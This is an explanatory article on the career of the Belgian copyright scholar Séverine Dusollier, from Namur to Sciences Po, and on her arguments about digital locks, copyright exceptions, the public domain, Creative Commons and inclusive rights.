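# Séverine Dusollier: Her Career from Namur to Sciences Po and Her Work on Copyright

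## Who is Séverine Dusollier, and how did she come from Namur to Sciences Po?

Séverine Dusollier is a Belgian legal scholar who works on copyright. She is professor of intellectual property at the law school of Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris. She came there after nearly two decades at the University of Namur, in French-speaking Belgium, where she earned her doctorate, taught, and became director of a research centre on law and information technology. She has written mainly about digital locks on creative works, the public domain and other shared resources, and the reform of European copyright law, a debate that now extends to generative AI.

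### Copyright and European directives

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their original works, such as novels, songs, films and computer programs. These rights let them authorise or forbid uses such as copying the work, selling copies, performing it or putting it online. In the European Union, the rights arise when the author creates the work, without registration, and generally last until seventy years after the author's death. Many authors transfer their rights to a publisher, record label or film producer, so the person who enforces copyright is often not the author. Lawyers therefore use the term "rightholder" for whoever holds the rights.

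The law also limits these rights through exceptions, which allow some uses without the rightholder's permission, such as quoting a work in a review or making a copy at home for private use. Some exceptions are free, and others require payment. In many European countries, the price of a blank disc or memory card includes a small levy that compensates rightholders for private copying. A user infringes copyright by doing something covered by an exclusive right without permission or an applicable exception. Much of the argument in copyright law is about how far the rights and exceptions extend.

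National parliaments still write most copyright law in Europe. Belgium and France each have their own, and the European Union brings national laws closer together through directives. The European Commission proposes a directive, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopt it. The directive requires every member state to achieve a result but lets each choose how. National parliaments then have a fixed period to transpose the directive, which means passing or amending laws to achieve that result. If a state does this late or incorrectly, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. National judges can also ask that court what the directive means.

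National laws can still differ after transposition. Directive 2001/29/EC on copyright in the information society (the 2001 Directive) contains one mandatory exception and twenty optional ones, so a use that is lawful in one country can infringe copyright in another. The directive leaves states less choice on other points. For example, it requires them to prohibit breaking technological measures, the digital locks that control access to a work or the copying of it. The Belgian legislature then adopted its own provisions, and Dusollier (2004) wrote her doctorate, *La protection appropriée des mesures techniques en droit d'auteur*, on these locks.

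### Namur

Her biographies leave out where and when she first studied law. The University of Namur's research portal lists the doctorate as her only degree. Coursalytics' *Séverine Dusollier*, a course directory's copy of an older Sciences Po biography, also begins with the doctorate, then goes back to 1996, when she started as a researcher at Namur. That was a good time to start on digital copyright, because in December 1996 the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) concluded the first treaties to call for states to protect digital locks.

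Dusollier joined the Centre de Recherches Informatique et Droit (CRID), a centre for research on computing and law. Yves Poullet directed it and was also dean of the law faculty at the time of her doctorate. The centre later became CRIDS, the Research Centre in Information, Law and Society. By the time Dusollier ran it, it had more than 40 researchers, including sociologists, philosophers, economists and communication scholars alongside the lawyers, according to her biography on Coursalytics. They did commissioned work as well as their own research, and Dusollier took part in projects for the Belgian government, the European institutions, WIPO and UNESCO. CRIDS is now part of the Namur Digital Institute, according to the University of Namur's profile of one of its researchers, *Élise Degrave*.

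Dusollier spent part of 2001 as a research associate at the University of California, Berkeley, three years before she finished her thesis. The stay was relevant to her thesis because the United States had been first to legislate on digital locks, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and American scholars had been arguing about the results ever since. André Lucas, a copyright professor at the University of Nantes who sat on her jury, wrote in his preface to the published thesis that she handled American law with an ease rare in a European.

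The university awarded the doctorate on 12 May 2004. Poullet supervised the thesis, and Michel Coipel presided over the jury, which included Lucas, Étienne Montero, the Belgian copyright scholar Alain Strowel and Jane Ginsburg of Columbia University, one of the best-known American copyright specialists. The portal lists the thesis twice, once as *La protection appropriée des mesures techniques en droit d'auteur*, labelled a doctorate in political and social sciences, and once as *Pour une protection appropriée des mesures techniques en droit d'auteur*, labelled a doctorate in legal studies. The two entries are for the same thesis, since their date, supervisor and jurors match. It was a law thesis, because the author's note in the book gives her title as "docteur en droit".

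The thesis came out as a book under a third title, *Droit d'auteur et protection des œuvres dans l'univers numérique* (copyright and the protection of works in the digital world). In it she accepted legal protection for digital locks, provided that it preserved copyright's exceptions. Lucas called the thesis pioneering and ranked Dusollier among the very best writers on copyright in Europe. Poullet, in a foreword dated October 2004, wrote that it placed her among the few people who count in the field. Prefaces tend to be generous, and Poullet acknowledged speaking as her supervisor, but Lucas's praise is easier to believe because he attached several reservations to it.

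By then she held two positions at Namur. The author's note in Dusollier's book describes her as a *maître de conférences*, or lecturer, who taught copyright and the law of the information society, and as head of CRID's department of intellectual property. *Séverine Dusollier*, an undated note by the Brussels arts organisation Constant, describes her as still heading the department and also leading Creative Commons Belgium, the local branch of a project for open copyright licences. The French version of the note gives her rank as *chargée de cours*, a junior rank in Belgian academia, while the English version gives it as "professor", which looks like a loose translation.

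She eventually became a full professor, and taught property, competition law, media law and information technology law as well as copyright. She also helped supervise doctoral research. From January 2008 she was co-investigator on T. Sanou's thesis project about what the public domain could mean for developing countries.

Dusollier also held a Jean Monnet fellowship, a postdoctoral research post, at the European University Institute in Florence in 2005–2006. In 2011 she was a fellow of the Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts at Columbia, Ginsburg's university.

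It is less clear when she became director of the centre. It was after October 2004, when Poullet signed his foreword as director, and the older Sciences Po biography places it before her move to Paris without giving a year.

### The move to Paris

Dusollier's first recorded contact with Sciences Po was a visit. The University of Namur lists her as a visiting researcher there from 6 January to 31 March 2014, while her Sciences Po biography lists her as a guest professor in 2013–2014. These are almost certainly the same stay, with the biography giving the academic year and a more senior title. In March she also chaired a committee for the European Commission, and in April she taught for four days at CEIPI, the intellectual property institute of the University of Strasbourg.

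No biography gives the date of her permanent appointment, but it probably followed within the year. The last activity listed for her on the Namur portal is a talk in Brussels on 27 May 2014. She also began work in 2014 under a grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research. Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité EDD* (2024), an evaluation of the law school's research by the French agency that assesses universities, counts the grant as the school's own from that year. The portal also lists her as leader of a Namur project that ran from 2012 to the end of 2015, which could suggest a later move. But an end date set at the start of a four-year project is weak evidence of where its leader was working by the last year, and 2014 remains the most likely date. The older Sciences Po biography already gives her title as professor.

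Sciences Po's law school was unusual in France, where law faculties are old and mostly organised by branch of law. It opened in 2009 and recruited abroad from early on. According to Hcéres, about a third of its permanent academics came from outside France, including two from Belgium. The agency attributed this partly to flexible contracts. Some full professors are civil servants on the national university scale, and others are private-law employees of the foundation behind Sciences Po, so a scholar from another country's system can join without first going through the French one.

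She kept her ties with Namur. In 2018 she and three colleagues from there, Élise Degrave, Cécile de Terwangne and Robert Queck, edited a volume of nearly 800 pages in Poullet's honour, which appeared in the centre's series.

### Directing research at the law school

In 2020 Dusollier became scientific director of the law school's research centre, the same year Sébastien Pimont became dean. The centre's members elect a candidate for director, the dean's office puts the name forward, and the management of Sciences Po makes the appointment. Hcéres found this process rather complicated and wondered what would happen if the three disagreed. The director also sits on the board that runs the whole school, which meets every week.

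The centre is smaller than a typical French law faculty but richer than most. It is one of eleven research centres at Sciences Po and has about 15 per cent of the institution's research staff. The evaluation gives inconsistent figures for its size. The text lists 25 academics and 43 doctoral students at the end of 2022, while the table lists 21 academics and 52 doctoral students. The table also lists four permanent support staff, whom the text may have included in its 25 academics. On either count the centre had grown since the previous evaluation, and it planned to hire ten more academics within five years.

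Its research covers three areas: legal cultures and humanities; the political economy of law; and globalisation, crises and transitions. The second includes the critique of the economics of property, and Dusollier's work on shared resources fits best there. Members share a critical approach to law, much of it American in origin, and ask what lawyers are doing when they make legal arguments and who benefits from the results. The approach also draws on feminist theory, the study of law and literature, and the social study of technology.

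The evaluators, five academics under Pierre Bonin of the University of Paris 1, admired the centre's output. They counted more than 730 publications, including 69 monographs, and noted how well the centre looked after newcomers and doctoral students, all of whom had funding. They were less happy with how the centre described its work. Its three headings were so broad that they seemed to have been drawn up afterwards to make separate projects look coherent. The committee thought that a team of limited size claiming competence over all of law risked diluting its research and appearing to import American academic fashions. It also regretted that the centre had won few large grants. It named Dusollier's grant as one of the successes but noted that it fell outside the period under review.

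Some of this predates her term, since the evaluation compares the centre with its state in 2017. The complaint about strategy does too, as the previous evaluation, in 2018, had already asked for a strategy. The centre expanded while she ran it, but what held it together remained an open question.

One grant from those years came from the McCourt Institute, which funds research on technology for the common good. It paid for "Towards a New Digital Rule of Law", a project on artificial intelligence and discrimination that began in 2022 and was close to Dusollier's own field. Gray (2025) reproduced the programme of the project's closing conference, held at the law school on 1 and 2 December 2025, in *public data cultures in Paris, 2nd December 2025*. Dusollier sat on the scientific committee and chaired a session on whether openness can bring about digital justice. The speakers included Yochai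 Benkler of Harvard, a leading theorist of shared production on the internet, and Jonathan Gray himself, who teaches at King's College London.

By then, or soon afterwards, she had handed over the research centre. Max Planck Law's *New Cooperation Agreement with Sciences Po Law School* (2026), a 5 February notice from the German network of legal research institutes, lists Guillaume Tusseau as the centre's director. Directors now serve for five years, and a term of that length starting in 2020 would have ended in 2025.

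The fullest recent account of her posts is *Séverine Dusollier*, an undated biography in PARSE Journal, a journal of artistic research to which she has contributed. It still lists her as director of the research centre, so it describes her position before February 2026. It also lists her as professor of intellectual property, member of the law school's doctoral committee and head of the master's programme in innovation law. Hcéres mentions only two master's degrees at the school, in legal careers and in economic law, so the innovation programme is presumably a branch of the second.

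The same biography lists a senior chair at the Institut Universitaire de France, a national scheme that frees selected academics for research. According to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Les nominations à l'Institut Universitaire de France*, members stay at their own university, teach less and receive research money for five years, and senior members can have a second five-year term. Without the year of her appointment, it is unclear whether she still holds the chair in late 2026. She has also continued to work outside the school. IViR's *Dusollier, S*, a publication list at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, includes her as a signatory of the European Copyright Society's early 2025 opinion on generative AI.

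## What did she argue about digital locks?

Dusollier argued that the law should protect digital locks only as far as they enforce copyright, and that locks should not block uses the law allows. She mainly criticized the 2001 Directive, which she thought let rightholders decide both matters.

### Three layers of protection

Some technological measures, like passwords or the encryption on a film, control access to a work. Others, like the systems record companies put on music CDs in the early 2000s, limit copying. DVDs also carry region codes, so a disc bought in Asia will not normally play on a European machine.

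In her thesis, Dusollier described three layers of protection around a digital work: copyright, the digital lock, and the anti-circumvention rules, which forbid breaking the lock or supplying tools to break it. Other scholars had already identified such layers, and some counted four, but Dusollier also worked out how the extra layers affected copyright as a whole.

Suppose someone buys a film on DVD in a country with an exception for private copying and wants a second copy to use at home. The exception allows that copy, but the DVD's digital lock blocks lawful and unlawful copies alike. Under the 2001 Directive, removing the lock is illegal, even to make a copy that copyright law allows. Selling a program that removes it is also illegal, so the buyer has no lawful way to make the copy.

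Dusollier (2006), in *L'introuvable interface entre exceptions au droit d'auteur et mesures techniques de protection*, separated two questions that this example raises: whether the rightholder must provide a way to make the copy, and whether the buyer may break the lock. France's 2006 law punished people who broke a lock by their own means but not those who used a ready-made tool. An ordinary user could therefore escape punishment, although nobody could lawfully supply the tool.

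Belgium's 2005 law instead punished people for breaking a lock only if they knew, or had good reason to think, that this could facilitate copyright infringement. But it presumed that breaking a lock did facilitate infringement, and left the accused to prove otherwise. In *Les nouvelles dispositions belges en matière de protection technique du droit d'auteur*, Dusollier (2005) thought parliament had meant to spare people making private copies. She found the wording too ambiguous to guarantee this, and objected to reversing the burden of proof in a criminal law.

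The third layer can also cover acts that the first does not. Article 6 of the directive protects any technology designed to prevent acts that the rightholder has not authorised. Locking a work shows that the rightholder does not authorise whatever the lock blocks, so almost every lock qualifies. Dusollier gave the example of an e-book that stops its owner from rereading a chapter or enlarging the print. Copyright gives rightholders no control over rereading, but an owner who disabled the lock could face prosecution.

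Locks can also affect the public domain. Belgian law does not protect a lock used only on Molière's plays. But if publishers use the same lock on a new novel by Amélie Nothomb, anyone who sells the means to break it will probably be liable, even if the buyers only want to read Molière.

### Article 6(4) and its weaknesses

The United States and Australia dealt with the conflict between locks and exceptions by excusing some users who break locks. That is little help to people who lack the skill to break one. Article 6(4) of the 2001 Directive is instead meant to let people make lawful uses without breaking the lock.

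Rightholders have the first chance to accommodate exceptions. They can supply unlocked copies, reach agreements with libraries, or design locks that allow for exceptions, such as a system that recognises teachers and lets them copy a passage. If rightholders do nothing, the member state must take "appropriate measures" to make them provide the means of using the exception. The user must already have lawful access to the work, so a library can ask for a way to make an archive copy of a database it has bought, but cannot demand one it has not paid for. For private copying, the state may step in but does not have to, and rightholders may limit the number of copies.

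Dusollier (2001), in *Les mesures techniques dans la directive sur le droit d'auteur*, said that European lawyers had rarely seen such an incomprehensible text. She still credited the legislature with boldness, since no other had tried to build exceptions into the use of locks. While governments were still transposing the directive, she set out four of its weaknesses in *Fair use By Design in the European Copyright Directive of 2001*, an article for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

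The first problem was the reliance on voluntary measures. The directive does not say how long a state should wait for rightholders to act, or how good their measures must be, so a minimal measure might be enough to keep the state from intervening. Belgium later fixed part of this by requiring adequate measures within a reasonable time and letting users go to court.

Article 6(4) also covers only some exceptions. Besides the optional rule on private copying, it safeguards seven:

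- photocopying;
- copying by libraries, schools, museums and archives;
- temporary recordings by broadcasters;
- copies of broadcasts made by non-commercial social institutions;
- teaching and research;
- uses for people with disabilities;
- public security.

Parody and news reporting are missing from the list of safeguarded exceptions, although they serve freedom of expression and of the press. In 2001 Dusollier considered whether the legislature had picked exceptions whose users rightholders could easily identify and negotiate with. She rejected this explanation because the list includes photocopying, which anyone may do, and omits news reporting, although the newspapers that need that exception are easy to identify. The exceptions were also optional, so a state that had not adopted one had nothing to safeguard, as was the case for teaching in France at the time.

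Her third objection concerned on-demand services. The safeguard does not apply to works that people can access under agreed contract terms, at a time and place they choose. The record industry had asked for this exclusion, arguing that a business lending music for a weekend party would collapse if customers could keep private copies. Dusollier feared that the wording would cover most of the internet, since a website can easily make visitors accept a contract. This objection has held up best, because the exclusion closely fits the film and music subscriptions that have since replaced many discs.

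The last weakness was the freedom the directive leaves to contracts. For Dusollier, a European copyright exception marks the limit of the author's exclusive right and is not only a defence in court. Its purpose is to make permission unnecessary, so little of it remains if users have to negotiate for it. Rightholders also have the stronger bargaining position, because they design the lock and write the terms. She concluded that exceptions negotiated this way would be a poor substitute for those a legislature had debated in public.

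### What the thesis proposed

The argument about contracts depends on the thesis's theory of where copyright ends. Larcier, a Brussels legal publisher, published the thesis as a book in 2005. A 620-page updated edition, which a bookseller lists as Dusollier, Lucas and Poullet's *Droit d'auteur et protection des oeuvres* (2007), added the French and Belgian laws on digital locks.

According to Lucas's preface, Dusollier at first rejected any legal protection for digital locks but later softened her position. In the thesis she accepted that authors were losing control over how others exploited their works, and that locks could help restore it. But the WIPO treaties of 1996 require "appropriate" protection, which she took to mean protection that keeps copyright's balance between authors and the public.

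Her first proposal was to limit the author's power to acts that bring a work to the public, such as publishing it, broadcasting it or selling copies. Reading a book or watching a film would fall outside that power. She drew on Kant and Habermas and rejected economic accounts she found too simple. In Poullet's summary, the two philosophers based copyright on the need for a space of public discussion. Digital technology complicates the proposal, because a computer makes a temporary copy whenever it displays a work, and European law counts such copies as reproductions. She criticised that rule, and Lucas found her criticism persuasive.

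He was more sceptical of her claim that locks lead to an "access right", an exclusive power to authorise or forbid the enjoyment of a work. Later developments partly support him, because the directive's text created a real risk of such a right but had not yet established one. Dusollier (2014), in *The protection of technological measures*, quoted a 2007 report in which the European Commission said that Article 6 protects only locks restricting acts within the exclusive rights. Britain, Austria, Denmark and Germany had written similar limits into their laws. Belgium had copied the directive's broad wording, but she had suggested in 2005 that judges there could read it narrowly.

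Her second proposal was to preserve exceptions against locks. In the thesis, an exception is a limit on the author's power, rather than a right users hold over a work or a favour the author may withdraw. Some exceptions, such as quotation and parody, protect civil liberties, while others, such as private copying and teaching, protect legitimate interests. She treated all of them as mandatory, meaning that a contract cannot remove them.

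Lucas objected to the word "all", which he found hard to reconcile with her more cautious suggestion that a lock by itself might get around the ban on such contracts. If a contract cannot forbid a private copy but a lock can prevent it, the mandatory rule achieves little. Her own grouping of exceptions also suggests a distinction she did not draw. The case for making an exception mandatory is stronger for quotation, which is based on freedom of expression, than for private copying.

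She meant the theory to apply widely. The thesis starts from Belgian law and moves freely between French and American law. She reasoned that national rules on locks came from the same treaties and that legislatures had copied one another. Lucas replied that she too often merged different legal systems and treated all kinds of work alike. Her later research supports him on the second point. European law protects software locks separately and more weakly, banning only tools whose sole purpose is to break them, so the outcome of several cases could depend on whether the judge classified a video game as software.

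The thesis ends with an "ideal" Article 6, which she wrote to replace the existing one and stop anti-circumvention rules from defeating exceptions. She thought the change was still possible because the directive provided for a review every three years. In the meantime, Belgium could add mediation and regular evaluation to its court procedure. The European Union has never adopted her text, and Article 6 still has its 2001 wording.

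### Why so few users complained

Some users went to court at first. In Belgium, the consumer association Test-Achats sued record companies over copy-protected CDs. In France, *Studio Canal v Perquin*, a dispute over a DVD of David Lynch's *Mulholland Drive*, reached the highest civil court in February 2006. The judges relied on the three-step test, an international rule that permits exceptions to copyright only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the author. They held that normal exploitation in the digital environment could justify blocking private copies. Dusollier replied that the test exists to limit exceptions, and that the court was using it to decide how much power a lock may give copyright holders.

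After that, there were few court decisions. In her 2014 chapter, subtitled "much ado about nothing or silent remodeling of copyright", Dusollier surveyed decisions from Britain, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. She found few cases in which companies had used the rules for purposes unrelated to copyright. One was a Belgian prosecution for unlocking the SIM cards of mobile phones.

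Modchips, which let a games console play imported and home-made games as well as pirated ones, were harder to classify. Most courts condemned their sale. Some judges in Spain, Italy and France saw no sufficient link with copyright, but higher courts overruled the Italian and French decisions. A Milan court referred the issue to the Court of Justice, which held in January 2014 that the directive protects only locks aimed at acts that need the copyright owner's authorisation. It also told national courts to consider whether a less restrictive lock would have given comparable protection. The ruling is close to what Dusollier had wanted, at least on the scope of the third layer.

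There had been even fewer lawsuits over copyright exceptions. France had created an authority to hear users' complaints about locks, but it had received none by the time of its 2008 report. In Belgium, nobody had used the new court procedure. Dusollier considered several explanations. Record companies had dropped copy protection on CDs because customers hated it. German scientific publishers had agreed to let libraries make archive copies, so private negotiation had worked better there than her earlier criticism implied. Few people would sue over a copy of a disc that cost a few euros, but she gave this explanation less weight because associations entitled to sue on users' behalf had not done so either.

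Her main explanation was that the locks themselves had changed. Newer systems allowed a set number of copies on a set number of devices instead of blocking all copying. She borrowed the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's contrast between older institutions that confine people and newer ones that let them move while adjusting what they may do. iTunes customers could make enough copies to be satisfied, and the seller's limits became the norm even where the law allowed more. She argued that copyright was changing from control over bringing works to the public into control over how each person receives them, though no legislature had decided that it should.

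Dusollier's account is plausible, but users' silence is weak evidence for it, because satisfied users would be silent too. A 2009 study by Patricia Akester offers some independent support. Akester interviewed rightholders and users, and users told her that locks were harming them. The iTunes example is less convincing. Apple had removed the locks from its music in 2009, five years before Dusollier's chapter appeared, so music had moved away from locks. Her account fits films, e-books and streaming better.

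### What changed in 2019

Dusollier returned to exceptions in *Unlimiting limitations in intellectual property*, a chapter in Ghidini and Falce's *Reforming intellectual property* (2022), for which 19 scholars wrote about the reforms they considered most pressing. By then the European Union had dealt with some of her earlier objections, but only for new exceptions.

The 2019 Directive created four exceptions that every member state must adopt: text and data mining for scientific research, text and data mining by anyone, digital teaching, and preservation copies by libraries, museums and other heritage institutions. This requirement removes the oddity of safeguarding exceptions that a state was free not to adopt. The duty to make locks accommodate exceptions applies to all four, even when the work comes from an on-demand service. Contracts cannot override them either, except for mining by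 anyone, where rightholders can opt out.

Rightholders still have the first chance to find a solution, and states step in only if they fail. The 2001 rules also continue to govern the older exceptions, including private copying. A person who buys a locked film online today is therefore no better placed to copy it than the DVD owner was in 2001.

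## What does she propose for the public domain and shared resources?

In her work on digital locks, Dusollier had already pointed out that a publisher can lock Molière's plays even though anyone is free to copy them. She later proposed that the law address such works directly, first by giving the public domain a legal status of its own, and then by creating a new kind of right for resources that people share.

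### The study for WIPO

Dusollier's first proposal came from the *Scoping Study on Copyright and Related Rights and the Public Domain* (2010), which she finished that spring. WIPO commissioned it under its Development Agenda, a set of 45 recommendations meant to make its work more useful to developing countries. Under Recommendation 16, WIPO should consider preserving the public domain when it makes rules. Under Recommendation 20, it should promote rules that support a robust public domain, possibly with guidelines to help states identify what belongs to it. According to WIPO's notice of the study, its purpose was to make governments more aware of the subject and help them judge the benefits of a rich public domain.

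Dusollier (2011) compared the copyright laws of fourteen countries, including Algeria, Brazil, China, Denmark, Rwanda and the United States. She chose them to cover different regions, income levels and legal traditions. With help from national experts, she recorded what each country's copyright law leaves free, what else can restrict the use of that material, and whether the law protects the public domain. WIPO reissued the study as a committee paper the next year.

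She divided the public domain into five parts:

- ideas, facts, styles and methods, which copyright never protects;
- creations that fail a condition of protection, usually originality;
- works whose copyright has expired;
- material that legislatures exclude on policy grounds, mainly laws and court judgments;
- works whose authors have given up their rights.

The boundaries of the public domain varied from country to country. Copyright generally lasted fifty years after the author's death in China, Kenya and Rwanda, and seventy in Australia and Brazil. Australia's government held copyright even in its laws. Chile and Kenya expressly let authors renounce their rights, but Danish law probably did not allow it. In 2010 an American could lawfully download James Joyce's *Ulysses* from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, but Europeans had to wait until 2012. Anyone putting an old book online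 worldwide therefore has to check many countries' laws, and sometimes find out when an obscure author died.

Dusollier defined the public domain more narrowly for WIPO than she had before. In a 2007 chapter with the French scholar Valérie-Laure Benabou, she had included uses covered by copyright exceptions. She now left them out, because exceptions serve particular users in particular circumstances, while anyone may use a public domain work for any purpose. She also left out folklore and traditional knowledge, although copyright generally does not protect them. Developing countries had long resisted a definition that left their traditions free for others to exploit. Excluding them was sensible, and reflected the fact that free use for everyone can favour those with the money to exploit a resource.

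Even a work without copyright can be hard to use. In Algeria and Brazil, authors' moral rights, such as the right to object to distortion of a work, never expire. Algeria also charges for commercial use of public domain works. Trade marks, database rights and digital locks can bring back some control, although Dusollier wrote on the Open Knowledge Foundation's blog that many of these obstacles had only a limited effect. A work can also be free to use but unavailable. An unknown Mozart symphony would be in the public domain, but nobody could play it if the score had disappeared.

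### Why the absence of copyright is not enough

Most copyright laws treat the public domain as whatever copyright does not cover. Dusollier objected that this definition leaves the public domain vulnerable to every change in copyright. A parliament that extends the term of protection can remove works from the public domain, and courts that require very little originality for protection let fewer creations into it.

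A negative definition of the public domain also gives nobody a right to defend it. A company that registers an old image as a trade mark can enforce its right to that mark. Someone who wants to keep using the image can contest the trade mark, but the absence of copyright does not entitle them to keep the image free.

Dusollier found the beginnings of an alternative in France, whose Civil Code recognises things that belong to nobody and that everyone may use. Some French scholars include the public domain among these things, which would let judges stop people from regaining exclusive control over it. A Lyon court reasoned similarly in 2001, when two artists who had redesigned the Place des Terreaux, a historic square, sued a company that sold postcards of it. The court held that their copyright could not prevent people from reproducing the old buildings around their work. Dusollier approved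 of this reasoning only where the newer copyright would completely block free use of the older work. The case is a weak precedent because France's highest civil court confirmed the result in 2005 without mentioning the public domain. Chile had gone further by making it an offence to fraudulently claim economic rights in a public domain work.

She wanted people to identify public domain works with more certainty and to be able to obtain them in practice. She also wanted the law to guarantee that nobody could regain exclusive control of these works and that everyone could use them alongside others. Her recommendations included recognising an author's free and informed decision to give up copyright, building databases of public domain works, supporting libraries, and considering the measured effects on the public domain before extending copyright.

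Her boldest recommendation was to amend the 1996 WIPO treaties to forbid digital locks that stop people copying or sharing public domain works. Locks on products that consist mainly of such works, with a little copyrighted material added, would lose their legal protection. She did not propose shortening copyright terms, which she considered a matter for national policy. This made the study easier for governments to accept, but it left out the most direct way to enlarge the public domain.

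### How governments responded

Dusollier presented the study to WIPO's Committee on Development and Intellectual Property in Geneva in November 2010. As Saez (2010) reported in *Study Of Public Domain, Copyright At WIPO Offers Recommendations*, she told the meeting that copyright and the public domain were not antagonistic. She gave the example of Freud, whose copyright had recently expired in Europe and whose work publishers had brought out in several new editions in the first half of 2010. She also warned that a publisher could add a two-page introduction to a Shakespeare play, then use a lock protecting those pages to close off the whole book.

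The committee asked to discuss the study again at its next session, according to WIPO. Creative Commons later called the study vitally important to international copyright. The organisation had an interest in the outcome, as TechnoLlama's *Creative Commons statement on the public domain at WIPO* shows. It had created CC0, a tool for authors who want to give up their rights, and was worried that some countries' laws did not provide for this.

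Member states picked three of her recommendations for further work: recognising authors' decisions to give up copyright, developing tools to identify free works, and cooperating with cultural institutions. None of these required a change to the treaties. Even so, governments could not agree in May 2012 on whether more work was needed, according to *The Public Domain at WIPO CDIP/9* (2012), a report by Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain. The United States, the European Union, Switzerland and Norway opposed examining her recommendations further, while Algeria, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela wanted to continue.

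A proposal to study how authors give up copyright did survive. Intellectual Property Watch, the news service that had covered her presentation, reported in November 2012 that states had decided at their previous session to commission the study.

### Creative Commons and its critic in Belgium

Authors can also open up their works without waiting for governments, by using Creative Commons licences. Dusollier was project leader of Creative Commons Belgium, but her support for the licences was qualified. In *The Master's Tools v. The Master's House*, Dusollier (2006) supported them for some uses but criticised the thinking behind them. The title comes from the writer Audre Lorde, who argued that the master's tools would never dismantle the master's house. In Dusollier's version, the house is modern copyright and the tools are property rights and contracts.

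An author who uses a Creative Commons licence keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance to use the work. Users must credit the author. The author decides whether to allow commercial uses and changes to the work, and whether people who change it must share their versions on the same terms. These choices produce six standard licences. The permission lasts as long as the copyright, and the author cannot withdraw it from people already using the work under the licence.

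Dusollier valued the licences because they gave authors a cheap and clear way to let others use their work. They suited scientists, teachers and non-profit groups, who usually get their income from sources other than royalties. For example, one group of non-profit radio stations used them to share its broadcasts.

Her first objection was that the licences work as contracts, treating any use of a work as acceptance of their terms, much as commercial software licences do. Drawing on the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren, Dusollier argued that if courts enforce this rule for generous licences, companies can rely on it for restrictive ones, including those that take away uses allowed by copyright exceptions. The risk is real, but a judge could enforce a licence that adds freedoms and still strike out a term that removes a mandatory exception.

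She was more worried about artists' pay. She thought that Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor whose ideas led to Creative Commons, mainly defended people who wanted free access to works. By her count, he devoted one chapter of *Free Culture* to creators and thirteen to users' needs. Dusollier compared the expectation that artists should give their work away with the expectation that women should do housework for nothing. In both cases, people benefit from the work and come to regard it as a natural gift.

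Her example was a large, publicly funded Belgian theatre that regularly pressed playwrights to give up their royalties, which amounted to only three per cent of a play's income. She feared that it could now push them towards a Creative Commons licence. Even a licence limited to non-commercial use might not protect them, because it was unclear whether a subsidised theatre counted as commercial. But the theatre was already demanding free work without these licences, so the example is better evidence of playwrights' weak bargaining position than of harm done by Creative Commons, a harm she presented as a risk.

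Dusollier concluded that contracts could help restore the balance between authors and the public but could not replace legislation. By the time of the WIPO study, she viewed open licences more favourably and thought that encouraging them, with authors' consent, would help the public domain. She still found the meaning of "non-commercial" uncertain.

### From exclusivity to inclusivity

Open licences, the public domain and shared land all involve people using something together, but the law has no common term for the position of these users. Property law starts from an owner who decides who may come in. The alternative is usually called the "commons", but for Dusollier that word had no definite legal content. She addressed this problem in *The commons as a reverse intellectual property* (2013), a chapter subtitled "from exclusivity to inclusivity".

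Inclusivity became the subject of INCLUSIVE, the project funded by her European Research Council grant. PARSE Journal gives 2019 as the end of the grant, while other accounts give 2020. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, sets out two conditions for inclusivity. No user has the power to exclude the others, who hold matching entitlements to use the resource. Nobody can exercise their entitlement entirely alone, because each person's use depends on the others'.

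Copyleft software meets the first condition in an unusual way. A programmer releases a program under a licence that lets everyone copy, change and distribute it. Anyone who distributes a modified version must supply the source code, the text that programmers need to make further changes, and pass on the same freedoms, so no user can shut out the next one. But the programmer still owns the copyright, and the licence works because the programmer can sue people who break its terms. Dusollier sees no contradiction in this, since an exclusive right includes the freedom not to exclude anyone.

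The second condition applies mainly when people share their changes. Someone running the program at home hardly depends on other users, but a programmer improving someone else's version needs that person to have released the code. Under ordinary law, this arrangement consists of a copyright owner and a series of contracts. A copyleft licence is supposed to bind everyone who receives the program, but a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. A user who cannot get the source code may have no remedy of their own if the copyright owner does not want to sue.

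Participatory housing, where residents plan and run their homes together, has the opposite strengths. Suppose ten households build flats around a shared kitchen and garden. No household can keep another out of the kitchen, but together they can keep out outsiders, and each can lock its own front door. The first condition therefore holds only among members and for the shared spaces. The second holds much more strongly than for software. If one household uses the kitchen for a party, the others have to eat elsewhere, so they must agree on times, cleaning and repairs.

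Co-ownership law can record each household's share and divide the bills, but it does less to support the shared project because it treats each share mainly as a private asset. A household can often sell to someone who wants the flat but not the communal dinners, so the law may protect a departing household's investment better than the project itself.

The software is open to everyone but the housing belongs to a closed group, which makes it harder for the project to claim a unified theory of the commons. The final summary deals with this partly by placing property on three scales: from exclusion to inclusion, from individual to collective, and from ownership to non-ownership. The scales describe mixed cases well. But according to the CORDIS entry on its original objectives, the project promised a legal model of an enforceable "inclusive right", and a judge can't decide who should win a dispute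 from a position on a scale.

### Users' rights as inclusive rights

In a conference abstract, *Users' rights in copyright as inclusive rights*, Dusollier came closer to a rule that courts could apply. She proposed inclusive rights for people who rely on a copyright exception, use a public domain work, or hold a copyleft licence. The law would give each of them remedies to defend their use against interference.

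This proposal reunited exceptions and the public domain, which she had separated for WIPO. It also went further than her thesis, in which exceptions gave users no right over a work. Users could enforce an inclusive right, but they could not use it to exclude others.

The public domain fits her second condition poorly, because one person's reading of Molière does not depend on anyone else's. Dusollier could answer that each reader stays free to read a work only as long as nobody closes it to the others, but that nearly repeats the first condition.

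It is also unclear who would enforce such a right. An exclusive right has an identifiable owner with a reason to sue. If a publisher puts a digital lock on a Shakespeare play, every reader has the same complaint, but hardly any of them has lost enough to justify paying a lawyer. The law could let associations sue on everyone's behalf, but Belgian associations that already had this power over digital locks did not use it to defend exceptions. A public authority might do better if it had the money and the will to bring cases. Chile's criminal offence does not depend on finding someone to sue, but it covers only fraudulent claims.

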